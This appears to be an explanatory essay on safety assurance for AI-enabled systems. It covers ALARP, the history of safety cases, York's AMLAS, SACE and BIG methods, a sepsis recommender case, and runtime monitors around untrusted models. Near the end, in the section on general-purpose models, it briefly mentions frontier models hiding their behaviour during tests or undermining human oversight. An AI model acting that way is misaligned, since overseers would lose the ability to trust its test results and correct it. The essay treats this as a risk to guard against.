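# Safety assurance for AI-enabled systems as the technology changes

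## What safety assurance is and how AI strains it

Safety assurance means establishing justified confidence that the risk from a system is low enough for a stated use. Engineers who build reactors, aircraft and railways have practised it for decades, mostly by working out in advance what could go wrong and then showing an independent reviewer why the remaining risk is small. It now also has to cover AI-enabled systems, meaning whole systems of machines, software, people and procedures in which an AI model performs at least one function. Examples include a car that finds pedestrians with a neural network and a hospital ward where software recommends a dose and a nurse gives it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites harm that has already happened, including the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber car hit in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

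### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm means injury, death or damage to something people value. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm if conditions are unfavourable, such as fuel leaking near a hot pipe or a car's software having lost track of a cyclist. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace risk, uses "hazard" slightly more broadly, to mean anything with the potential to cause harm, including water on a staircase.

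Distinguishing hazard from risk is useful in practice. In an example from HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), a firm that stores a flammable liquid can stop using it, keep less of it, switch to a safer one or store it better. Stopping its use removes the hazard, while better storage lowers the risk but leaves the hazard in place.

Since no activity is free of risk, someone has to decide how much risk is low enough. HSE sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. By its definition, a risk is tolerable if society is willing to live with it for some benefit and is confident that somebody is controlling it properly, though not everyone exposed would agree to it. As the upper limit of the tolerable, HSE suggests a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose the risk. For a single industrial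 accident that kills 50 people or more, the limit is an estimated frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE concedes that the limits for individuals rarely affect decisions, partly because hazards that bad usually provoke public concern as well and partly because most British industries do much better. It also gives numbers for only a few kinds of risk, chiefly deaths, so much of what people fear from AI has no such limit.

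Under British law, an operator that stays under the limit must still bring the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a test that the Court of Appeal spelled out in 1949 in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the operator weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may refuse a safety measure only by showing that these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. In an ordinary cost-benefit test, a firm adopts a measure when its benefit exceeds its cost. Under ALARP, the firm must adopt the measure even when the cost exceeds the benefit, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. The larger the initial risk, the higher the ratio of cost to benefit must be before the firm can refuse. HSE gives no formula for this ratio, and its two examples are deliberately easy. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees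 is too much, but spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

Most of the time inspectors skip the arithmetic and compare a firm's precautions with recognised good practice. A new technology may have no good practice to compare with. HSE then wants the firm to follow whatever practice does exist, ask what more would reduce the risk, and do it unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate. A lot of AI falls into this category. (In 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, with no intention of changing the principles behind its tolerability framework.)

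These terms all apply to systems. An AI model only turns inputs into outputs, and whether a wrong output hurts anyone depends on the system around it. Habli and colleagues discuss a model that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. Such a model might recommend a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose pressure is already high. The error is a nuisance if a doctor sees the recommendation on a screen and checks the chart, but it could kill the patient if the model controls a pump directly. Engineers can also reduce the error in the model itself by penalising that recommendation during training, so the safety argument should cover both the model and the ward. The model's accuracy alone cannot show that the ward is safe, because a ward with an excellent model may still have a culture in which no one dares to contradict it.

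### A very small safety case

The usual way to set out such an argument is a safety case. Most writers take their definition from the UK's Defence Standard 00-56, which describes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated application and environment. Writing for KAN, the German commission on occupational safety and standards, Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering give an example. A product is safe if, among other things, its electrical hazard is under control. That holds if the power cable stays undamaged, which holds if the insulation is adequate. Each premise becomes a claim that needs its own premises, until the argument reaches a claim that can be checked against a test report. The safety case also lists assumptions, such as an experienced user or a current below some level.

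In an invented example, a hospital's radiologists read chest X-rays in order of arrival and get to every image within four hours. The hospital wants an AI tool that moves images with signs of a collapsed lung to the front of the queue.

The claim is that the tool is acceptably safe for ordering the queue. The operating context is adult patients at this one hospital, its two present scanners, and a radiologist who still reads every image. The argument is that the tool makes no diagnosis, so the only hazard it adds is overlooking an urgent image, which then waits behind others. The risk from that hazard is low because the tool seldom overlooks a collapsed lung, and because a timer written in ordinary software brings any image forward early enough for someone to read it within the old four hours. The evidence is a trial on 3,000 past images from the same scanners, in which the tool flagged 194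 of 200 collapsed lungs, and test records in which the timer worked every time, including with the AI switched off.

A good reviewer would question the word "only". Radiologists might read unflagged images less carefully because they take the missing flag for an all-clear, which would be a second hazard that the argument leaves out. Safety engineers call a specific reason for doubt like this a defeater. The hospital would have to answer it, perhaps by measuring how often radiologists miss things in unflagged images before and after the tool arrives. The stated context matters just as much. If a children's hospital adopted the tool, the evidence would still be accurate, but the case would no longer support the claim.

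Real safety cases are far longer, and their defenders value the preparation more than the document. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a survey of the British record by an Australian offshore-safety official, describes a 1970s oil platform that later had an extra pipeline added. While preparing the safety case, the operator noticed long stretches of pressure-relief pipework with no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing this before any regulator had asked.

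### From Windscale to Grenfell

British industry developed the safety case, usually after a disaster. In autumn 1957, the core of Windscale Pile No. 1, a reactor that produced plutonium, caught fire. The accident is rated level 5 on the international nuclear event scale. In *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1*, Hampshire (2025) draws the lesson that combining parts that each carry their own risks into a working system can create further risks. The fire led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate (Nuclear Engineering International, *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*).

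Most histories date the safety case to 1965. The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* consolidated earlier Acts and requires every nuclear plant to have a licence, but according to Wilkinson, the duty to produce and maintain an adequate safety case comes from one of the licence's standard conditions.

Chemical plants came next. In 1974 an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people on the site after a badly executed modification to the plant, and in 1976 there was an accident at Seveso in Italy. By 1984 British manufacturers with dangerous substances on site had to write a safety report assessing their own potential for a major accident. The offshore oil industry had not adopted this approach when the Piper Alpha platform exploded on 6 July 1988, killing 167 men. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each of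 their installations (quoted in Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Railways and defence also adopted safety cases.

High-rise housing is the latest sector to adopt safety cases. The law for England changed after the fire at Grenfell Tower killed 72 people in 2017, and the government's guidance *Preparing a safety case report* now applies to residential buildings that have at least seven storeys or are at least 18 metres tall, and that contain two or more homes. The report has to cover structural failure and the spread of fire or smoke.

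Accidents were only part of the reason industries adopted safety cases. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed six industries and found that each was also going through economic, organisational and technical change at the time, and wanted regulation flexible enough to cope with it. The spread of safety cases does not prove that they work. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes one that missed the risk that destroyed the RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230 in 2006.

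### Fixed rules or goals

Safety cases go together with goal-based regulation, which specifies an outcome and leaves the operator to show how to reach it. Wilkinson's example is the Factories Act of 1961: "Every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced". The factory has to work out which parts are dangerous and what sort of fence is enough. Prescriptive regulation instead specifies the measures or tests that a system must satisfy. Wilkinson quotes British regulations of 1965 under which nobody could use a power press after its tools were set until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it.

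The main reason for preferring goals is that technology changes quickly. A rule that prescribes a specific measure reflects what its drafters knew at the time, and Habli and colleagues argue that in a fast-moving industry such rules risk lagging behind the state of the art. The people who build and run a system also know better than the regulator how to make it safe, which Kelly (2011), one of the main developers of safety-case methods, calls the knowledge imbalance. A firm under prescriptive rules can meet every requirement without understanding its own risks. Adler and Kläs apply this point to AI in their KAN article, arguing that lawmakers should set the claims at the top of the safety argument, because a detailed requirement lower down may cost money and constrain the design without contributing to any valid argument for safety.

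Prescriptive rules have a better record than this suggests. The power-press rules were widely credited with a dramatic fall in accidents, though Wilkinson believes that active inspectors deserve part of the credit. Goal-based rules require more of both firms and regulators. Sujan and colleagues report that the change from fixed rules confused some firms, which needed detailed guidance on what "reasonably practicable" meant, and that regulators had to acquire expertise before they could judge firms' arguments. Even Cullen, whose report favoured offshore rules made up mainly of goals, expected that some detailed prescription would still be necessary, according to the government's statement to Parliament in Hansard (1990). In practice, regulation combines goals and prescription. Once the offshore regulator accepts an operator's safety case, the measures in it become binding, and running the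 platform in any other way is an offence.

Rapid change can also be a problem for goal-based regulation. A goal such as ALARP gets most of its practical content from established good practice, and a technology that changes too fast for fixed rules may also change too fast for good practice to settle. Goal-based regulation of AI therefore depends heavily on the judgement of the people who write the safety arguments and the people who review them.

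### Four properties that strain the method

These methods were developed for machines whose designers could say what each part was for and how it should behave, which designers of AI systems often cannot do.

The principles of software safety assurance assume that software starts from written requirements. A model instead learns its behaviour from data, and nobody has a full specification of it. For example, nobody can write a complete requirement for a network that recognises pedestrians, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The data stand in for the missing specification, which is why Habli and colleagues put the justification of training and test data at the centre of the argument for a single-purpose model. In the X-ray example, the images are the closest thing to a statement of what the tool should detect. If they include few patients with old scarring on the lungs,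 nobody can find that gap by checking the images against a written specification.

The reasons for a neural network's output are hard to inspect. An engineer can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to particular lines of code, but a neural network computes its output from a vast set of learned numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. The X-ray tool missed six collapsed lungs out of 200. Unless somebody can find out what those six had in common, the hospital knows roughly how often the tool fails but very little about when. This opacity also weakens the standard fallback of having a human check the machine. Large language models produce false statements that look plausible, and a checker who sees only the statement has little evidence for judging whether it is true.

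AI-enabled systems also change after release. The developer may retrain the model, the supplier may replace it, or the patients, scanners and staff around it may change while the model stays the same. Safety engineers have dealt with dangerous changes before, and the Flixborough plant exploded after a modification to its pipework. Fitters know when they have altered pipework, but a hospital that rents a model over the internet may not know when the supplier has altered it. The established answer is to continue assurance throughout a system's life. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the safety case as a document that engineers maintain and revise from the start of development to decommissioning. This was already demanding for plant that changed at the pace of engineering projects. Where an accepted safety case binds the operator, as it does offshore,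 a model that changes every few weeks could put the operator outside the terms of its safety case before anyone has reviewed the change.

The last difficulty is that one model can serve many uses. A safety case needs a stated application and operating context, but a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, is by definition built without a single final use in mind. Its developer does not know what a hospital, bank or car maker will do with it, and the hospital knows very little about how it was trained. Research is divided in the same way. Habli and colleagues distinguish "downstream" work, which assures a system for a defined purpose, from "upstream" work on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Upstream work examines whether a model could do grave damage wherever it is used, for instance by helping someone to make a biological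 weapon. Showing that it could not would still leave open whether the model is fit to advise on a dose of vasopressor.

People hold four views on how safety assurance should respond to AI. Many safety engineers hold that their established principles still apply, and Feakins and colleagues complain that people working on frontier models have adopted the term "safety case" without the discipline of maintaining the case throughout a system's life. Others would treat the AI as untrusted and check it from outside, with a separate runtime guard that blocks or replaces unsafe output. A third group thinks developers must argue that the model itself is safe, whatever system it is later used in. Some critics think safety arguments mislead the people who write them, so independent hazard analysis should come first. These groups disagree about whether anyone can foresee the effects of AI, how much confidence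 tests can give, and whether assurance can keep up with a system that changes.

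## The view that established safety principles carry over to AI

Researchers at the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a partnership between the University of York and Lloyd's Register Foundation, make the fullest case that safety engineers can keep their established principles when a system contains AI. They accept that a neural network differs from any software that engineers have assured before, but argue that engineers still have to answer the same questions. For example, an infusion pump harms a patient if it delivers the wrong dose, whether its controller is a set of relays, a program or a trained model. In each case the engineer has to work out how the controller could cause a wrong dose, write requirements that prevent it, check that the controller meets them, and look for dangerous behaviour that nobody thought to rule out.

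This view has some support from the history of ordinary software, which has already behaved in ways its designers never intended and has killed people even when it met its specification. Habli and colleagues at York also make a good case against starting afresh. A model's accuracy does not show which of its errors would hurt someone, so they want engineers to connect every measurement of the model to a hazard. They think the complexity of AI calls for more of the traditional rigour.

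### The "4+1" principles

*The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013) sets out five principles found, often only implicitly, in the software standards for aircraft, railways and cars. It calls them "4+1" because the last, about confidence, applies to each of the other four. A companion paper, *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013), explains how to build safety arguments on them. Both papers concern software that people write line by line. Most of the detail on learned models comes from *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021).

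Under Principle 1, engineers define safety requirements for the ways software can contribute to a hazard of the whole system. Some infusion pumps had a fault called key bounce, in which the software read one keystroke as several, so an entry of 10 mL an hour could become 100. The requirement has to describe the particular failure that could hurt the patient, because a general requirement that the software be correct does little to prevent it.

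Engineers derive safety requirements for a learned model from hazards in the same way. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite that uses a neural network to detect wildfires and alert the emergency services. If the network misses a fire, help comes late, and if it reports a fire that does not exist, crews may be away when a real one starts. The requirements therefore include finding 95% of the active wildfires that the satellite's instrument captures, placing each within 200 metres of its true location, and raising no more false alarms than the current alert service, which averages 52 a month.

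Such numbers are harder to find when the model replaces human judgement. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a component to do and the explicit requirements they manage to write for it. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less dangerous than misreading it as 70, but an accuracy score counts each as one error. A human driver knows the difference without being told, but when a model takes over, somebody has to decide how much each kind of mistake matters, and how much risk is tolerable, before the car is on the road.

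Engineers then break each requirement down into more detailed ones, which under Principle 2 must preserve the original intent. The detailed software requirements for a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993 did not preserve it. The designers rightly wanted to keep the spoilers and thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft, from deploying in the air. In simplified form, the software allowed the spoilers only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots, and it allowed the reversers only if the weight condition held. The crew came in banked to the right because they expected a crosswind, and on the very wet runway the one wheel that touched down slid without spinning fast enough. Neither condition held even though the aircraft was on the ground, so the software blocked both the spoilers and the reversers, exactly as its detailed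 requirements specified. The aircraft left the runway and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

In machine learning, developers break a safety requirement down into measurable requirements on the model's output, and then into requirements on the data. Hawkins and colleagues start from a requirement that a car 50 metres from a crossing identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. For the model, this becomes a requirement that the box it draws around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. The training data must then reflect the intent of these requirements, and a failure to do so may go unnoticed. One example in the guidance is a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Men made up 93.6% of the patients in its training data, although doctors would also use it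 for women.

Principle 3 is that the software must satisfy its safety requirements. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because a software error shut down the descent engines too early, and its engineers had not tested the software well enough against transient signals from the touchdown sensors. For a learned model, the usual demonstration is a test on data that the developers never saw, sometimes together with a mathematical proof about part of its behaviour. Both cover only a small part of the conditions the model may meet. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that recognises 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction. That makes 16,856 combinations, without counting other conditions such as a dirty lens. An engineer may be able to prove that the network's answer for one image stays the same if the pixel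 values change by less than 0.06, but this gives almost no information about the network's performance in rain.

Software can meet all its written requirements and still do something dangerous, so under Principle 4 engineers must also identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the requirements do not mention. In 2005 the crew of a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur faced false warnings and dangerous autopilot movements before returning to Perth. One of the aircraft's accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software had correctly ignored it. But the designers had not made the software retain its record of the fault after a restart, so when a backup accelerometer also failed, the software started using the broken one again.

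An engineer could have found that flaw by going through the design and asking what each choice would do after a failure. A neural network's behaviour comes from training, and people mostly discover the dangerous parts by running it. AI therefore puts the most strain on the principle that established practice had developed least. In 2013 Hawkins and colleagues observed that hazard analysis of the software itself was the least discussed aspect of the principles in any of the standards they examined, because the standards treat safety analysis as a system-level task. The principle may carry over well, but engineers will have to invent many of the methods for applying it.

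The "+1" principle is that the level of confidence in the software should match its contribution to the risk of the system. The primary flight computer of the Boeing 777 is the only source of control over the aircraft's pitch, roll and yaw, so its makers gave it triple redundancy and produced extensive evidence for it, including mathematical proofs. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, a computer and a separate hard-wired system both protect the reactor. Their failures are independent enough that the computer needs less evidence than it would on its own.

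This principle lets engineers use models that they cannot fully vouch for, by limiting the harm the models can do. Habli and colleagues mention a drone with an AI component that stabilises its flight and a monitor that stops commands for sudden large changes of direction from reaching the propellers. The protection depends on how good the monitor is. A monitor can compare a propeller command with a fixed limit, but it usually has no independent record of what was on the road when an image classifier labels the road empty.

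### The BIG argument and its four parts

The principles don't specify how a whole safety case for AI should fit together. York's proposal for this is the BIG argument of Habli and colleagues. BIG stands for "balanced", because the argument weighs safety alongside values such as privacy and fairness, "integrated", because it joins social and technical claims in one chain of reasoning, and "grounded", because it builds on long-established safety practice. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*, John McDermid, the Centre's director, considers it applicable to shipping, cars and healthcare, among other sectors.

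The top-level argument is an ethics argument that uses a method called PRAISE (Principles-based Ethics Assurance). Its central claim is that the system's benefits, its remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are distributed equitably among everyone affected. The people making the case have to show, for instance, that no group bears the risk and gets none of the benefit. A cost-benefit test can miss this because it adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. People's autonomy matters for safety as well as for its own sake, because human oversight depends on it. York's example is a robot that helps people with limited movement to dress. The robot has to monitor someone who may be undressed, so making it safer may also make it more intrusive. Habli and colleagues concede that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements.

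The ethics argument rests on one or more system arguments, for which York offers *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues published the first edition in 2022, and Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues published version 1.1 in July 2026. Richard Hawkins said in a University of York statement that assurance must cover the system, its environment and the interactions between the actors in it.

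SACE has eight stages, which engineers repeat as they learn more. In outline, they describe the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios that could arise in it, and agree on a "safe operating concept", meaning the requirements and restrictions that keep those scenarios under control. They refine the requirements through successive levels of the design and verify the result. A separate part of the argument covers what the system does outside the stated context. Engineers also have to justify their confidence in important steps, especially in the claim that they have found all the hazardous scenarios.

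Written procedures don't fully describe the context in which an AI system will be used. Researchers studying how intensive care nurses give drugs by infusion found that the standard procedure calls for a written prescription first, but that in an emergency a nurse may start on a doctor's verbal instruction and get the prescription later. An AI system that refused to proceed without an electronic prescription would follow the procedure but remove a flexibility that patients sometimes need.

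Each system argument depends on arguments about the models inside the system. For a model with a specific purpose, York uses the AMLAS method. For a general-purpose model, the developer argues that each capability causes no unacceptable outcomes, either because it could not or because controls reduce the risk. Habli and colleagues adapted this approach from a proposal by Joshua Clymer and others, and say such arguments are at an early stage and have had no independent scrutiny. A safety case for a specific tool built on a general-purpose model can use both kinds of model argument.

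### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is the most detailed of York's methods. It takes the system's safety requirements as given, so a mistake in those requirements carries over into the argument about the model. Each stage produces a section of the safety argument and its supporting documents, and engineers may return to an earlier stage at any point.

The first stage, safety assurance scoping, produces the safety requirements for the machine learning component. These requirements do not yet refer to any machine learning technique. They take account of what surrounds the component, because a doctor who checks every output, or a second sensor of a different kind, may reduce what the component has to achieve. The engineers should also allow for automation bias, people's tendency to trust machines too readily.

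The second stage turns those into measurable requirements for the model and records how experts or simulations validated them. The requirements must always cover performance and robustness. Robustness here means performing well on inputs that are similar to the training data but not the same. For example, the component might have to recognise a person in any pose, or a tumour on an X-ray taken at a slight angle.

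Data management, the third stage, is the longest in the guidance. The engineers first write requirements for the data under four headings. The data are relevant if they match the place of use, so a model for British hospitals should learn from images taken on the X-ray machines those hospitals have. They are complete if they cover the conditions the system will meet, and balanced if no important group or condition is too rare. Their accuracy depends heavily on the labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which the same model made 30% fewer errors with labels that three specialists had settled by discussion than with labels decided by majority vote.

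The stage produces three data sets and a log of the decisions behind them. Developers train the model on the first and test it on the second. A separate team fills the third, the verification data, with realistic situations that might break the model, such as a car approaching on the wrong side of an icy road in fog. The team hides this data from the developers, who could otherwise train the model to pass the difficult cases without fixing the weakness behind them.

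In the fourth stage, the developers train several candidate models and choose one. They produce the model, their own test results, and a log of the reasons for their choices. A doctor can follow the reasoning of a decision tree, which may make it a better choice than a neural network for some predictions. Comparing candidates by overall accuracy is rarely enough. In one retinal study, the model classified urgent cases as routine 13 times, while one human specialist did so 20 times. These counts are a more useful measure of safety than an average over all types of error.

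Model verification, the fifth stage, produces test results, any proofs, and a log of how the team kept verification independent of development. How independent it has to be depends on how critical the model is. A separate data set may be enough for some systems, while others need a separate organisation.

The final stage is deployment. The engineers install the model in the real system and test it in realistic scenarios. They record the results and produce a log of erroneous behaviour, in which they predict how the model will go wrong and how the system should respond. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that is required to be right on only 80% of single images. The car compensates by taking the majority result over a series of images. This works if the errors are largely independent, but the detector could miss a pedestrian in an unusual costume in every image.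 The engineers also have to monitor the assumptions behind the safety argument during use, and repeat the stage when they update the component.

### A sepsis recommender from hazard to remaining doubt

Habli and colleagues report work on a model that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors for sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards which actions lead to good long-term results.

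The hazard is a sudden change in the dose of vasopressor. If the dose falls too quickly, blood pressure can drop dangerously, and if it rises too quickly, blood pressure can rise sharply or the heart can beat irregularly. The BIG paper doesn't state a system requirement in words, but a suitable one for the ward would be that no patient receives an abrupt change of dose unless a doctor has specifically decided on one. The ward could meet this requirement partly with a limit on the pump or a second signature, and the model would need to avoid recommending abrupt changes.

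To make the requirement for the model measurable, the York team counted a change between consecutive doses as large if it exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. They then compared the model's recommendations with what clinicians had done in the same 2,160 cases. The clinicians had made a large change in 60 cases, or 3%, and the model would have made one in 756, or 35%. Nothing in the model's training had discouraged abrupt changes. The team found the problem because they knew from the clinical hazard to look for large dose changes.

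A model can hardly learn to avoid sudden changes in dose if its inputs do not show them, so the team replaced one of the 48 input features, the time step, with the relative change in dose. A full data requirement under AMLAS would probably go further. It might specify how often the hospital must record doses and require data from enough patients whose doctors had good reason to change the dose quickly.

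The team also changed the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes, by adding the term λ × max(|V| − 0.75, 0). Here V is the recommended dose minus the previous one, and λ sets the penalty's weight. A change of 0.5 adds no penalty, while a change of 1.25 adds 0.5λ. The 0.75 in the training code is the same number that defines a large change on the ward. York's researchers call this traceability, and it lets a reviewer follow the reasoning from the patient to the mathematics and back.

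After retraining, the model recommended a large change in 170 of the 2,160 cases, or 8%. This big improvement came from treating a clinical hazard as a design requirement, but it falls well short of showing that the recommender is safe. The new rate is still nearly three times that of the clinicians. The team measured how closely the model resembled clinicians on past cases, and no patient received the doses it recommended, so the figures do not show whether patients would have done better or worse. AMLAS also requires a test on data hidden from the developers, and comparing the same cases before and after a change does not by itself meet that requirement.

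The correction may introduce a new hazard. Some of the 60 large changes that clinicians made were presumably right, because some patients deteriorate fast. A model penalised for every large change might raise the dose too slowly for them. A reviewer would want those patients analysed separately, and would then ask about the other ways the recommender could do harm.

### Use on other systems

Several teams have tried York's methods on other systems. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Markus Borg, Jens Henriksson and colleagues used AMLAS to write a safety case for the machine learning component of an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians. They count 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces, which suggests how much work a single component requires. None of them helped write AMLAS, so the guidance is at least clear enough for outsiders to follow. York's own researchers applied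 the approach to the wildfire satellite. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) presents a method, based heavily on SACE, that railway engineers can use while a system is still a concept, before anyone has invested much in it.

These projects show that engineers can carry out the methods and that doing so sometimes uncovers a hazard. They don't include comparisons with similar systems built using other methods, or accident records from years of service. Hawkins and colleagues promised to validate AMLAS with case studies when they published it in 2021. Four years later, Habli and colleagues were still calling urgently for case studies on actual AI systems in diverse domains.

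### Knowledge without certainty

Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, agree that nobody can be certain an AI-enabled system is safe. Even a much better sepsis study would leave some possibility of a fatal recommendation. Critics of AI sometimes conclude from this that nobody can honestly call such a system safe, but Kaas and Habli deny that knowledge requires certainty.

Kaas and Habli begin by separating facts from values. One person might claim that a lift is safe because its cables are a hundred times stronger than any load requires, and another might reply that the standard should be a thousand times. The cables' strength is a fact, but the choice of standard is a value judgement. Kaas and Habli hold that once people have settled the standard, "this lift is safe enough" is a descriptive claim that the lift meets it. They say the same of an AI system that predicts when a patient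 in intensive care can come off a ventilator, which can do harm if it happens too early or too late.

A safety claim can count as knowledge even though it might turn out to be false. Safety cases use informal arguments, which, unlike formal proofs from true premises, almost never guarantee their conclusions. This was true long before AI, and engineers have never been certain that a bridge or an aircraft was safe. Kaas and Habli adopt process reliabilism, a theory of knowledge in which a belief is justified if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs. A lucky guess that a system is safe is therefore not justified, even if the system is safe.

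This deals well with the demand for certainty, but it also sets a standard that safety cases have not yet met. If a belief in a system's safety is justified only when it comes from a reliable process, somebody should check how often systems with accepted safety cases turn out to be safe. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics have found little robust evidence of how effective safety cases are as a form of regulation, and that organisations adopt them because the approach looks sensible. Engineers may also favour evidence for the conclusion they already hold. For a new kind of AI, there is hardly any record to judge reliability by, so what is called "fallible knowledge" may sometimes be only well-organised opinion.

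Kaas and Habli also consider how engineers should communicate such claims to people with very different backgrounds. They borrow four rules of cooperative conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice, which require a speaker to give enough information, have good grounds for it, stay relevant and be clear. A safety case that mentions its main doubt only in an appendix would break at least the rule about clarity.

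### When nobody can describe the operating context

York's methods all depend on a description of where and how people will use the system. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* describes SACE as a method for "complex but known" domains, and critics can fairly object that many AI systems work in domains that are not known in that sense. A car on public roads may meet a fallen power line or a child in a cardboard robot suit. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* concedes that a complete definition for an open-world environment "could be an intractable task". If the description leaves out something important, engineers will not identify it as a hazard or write a safety requirement for it, and they will probably have no data on it.

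Proponents reply that the description need not be complete. The same paper recommends that engineers develop a targeted description step by step, adding detail where it matters for safety. SACE addresses operation outside the described context in a separate argument. For example, a self-driving car whose pedestrian detector works only in daylight can measure the light and hand control back to the driver when it gets too dark.

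This is a good reply where a sensor can measure the boundary. Light is easy to measure, but it is much harder for a system to detect that a patient differs in some important way from everyone in its training data. Hawkins and colleagues suggest statistical checks on how closely new inputs match the training data, which will catch some of the difficult cases. The system also needs a safe way to stop or hand over. If a satellite system cannot tell whether there is a fire, it can leave the decision to people on the ground, whereas the driver of a fast-moving car may have very little time to take over. So the objection limits the method more in some sectors than in others. It is not a reason to omit the description of the context, because a reviewer can at least tell an engineer what a poor description is missing.

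### When the model has no single purpose

The other main objection is that York has worked out its methods for narrow AI but only sketched them for other kinds. The evidence supports this. AMLAS focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples and then stays fixed during use. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, also at York, say in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) that AMLAS does not directly apply to reinforcement learning, the technique used in the sepsis recommender.

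Their extension shows roughly how much has to change when the technique changes. The scoping stage stays the same. In the requirements stage, engineers can no longer judge each output separately, because actions that look harmless individually may be dangerous in sequence. In their example, a simulated delivery vehicle may pass through an unsafe zone but must not spend more than 20 time steps there, and no single movement reveals whether it will comply. The data stage no longer produces three data sets, because the model generates its own experience as it learns. Instead, engineers write plans for training, internal testing and verification, and if training takes place in a simulator, they have to show that the simulator is accurate and covers the conditions of use. The four headings for data remain, but their meanings change. This is fairly good evidence for York's view, since the questions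 stayed the same while researchers replaced many of the methods. But they took four years to publish the extension, and it covers one technique that already existed when AMLAS appeared.

The University of York's methods apply less directly to general-purpose models. *The BIG Argument* presents York's approach as suitable for frontier models, but none of the three methods it lists (PRAISE, SACE and AMLAS) is specific to general-purpose models. Habli and colleagues reply that risk still depends on context, even if a few capabilities are alarming in any context. They want developers to establish with high confidence that a model does not hide its behaviour during tests or undermine human oversight, but they would judge its safety only once its intended setting is known. They also criticise existing frontier-model safety cases for their focus on capabilities in isolation.

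*Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities*, a July 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, suggests that more than York's software principles may carry over to AI. It compares older principles for assuring human organisations, principles for software and newer ones for AI, and finds that some of the organisational principles apply to AI more directly than they do through software assurance. People have long had to decide how far to trust colleagues whose reasoning they cannot inspect. Experienced practitioners who reviewed the comparison in a workshop nevertheless found critical gaps in data governance, explainability and the way people and autonomous systems work together.

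The gap in data governance is especially serious for anyone who builds on another company's model. Suppose a hospital rents a large language model to draft advice on vasopressor doses. The hospital can identify the hazards, write requirements, test the model on its own cases and monitor it in use, which covers four of the six stages of AMLAS reasonably well. It cannot carry out the other two stages, data management and model learning, because it did not choose the training data and may not be allowed to see them. In York's method, those two stages provide much of the reason to believe that good test results will hold for new patients. The hospital then has to rely on what the supplier discloses, or design the ward so that patients stay safe even when the model is wrong.

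## The view that an untrusted AI should be checked from outside

Some safety engineers would design the system from the start so that people stay safe even when the model is wrong, as that hospital eventually did. They doubt that anyone can establish enough confidence in a neural network to let lives depend on it, so they treat it as a black box that might output anything and base their confidence on the parts around it. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) distinguishes a model reliable enough for people's safety to depend on it ("safe AI") from a system that stays safe even if the model fails ("safe use of AI"). Winther and Fredriksen, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, write about AI that controls physical processes, such as industrial plants and vehicles.

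Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, develop the same idea for systems ranging from self-driving cars to large language models. Like the York researchers, they come from traditional safety engineering, and both groups put monitors around models. But York's AMLAS method also needs an argument about how developers chose the data and trained the model. Bloomfield and Rushby want assurance to depend on such an argument as little as possible because, as they explain in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), nobody knows exactly how a learned model works.

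### What it costs to make the model itself safe

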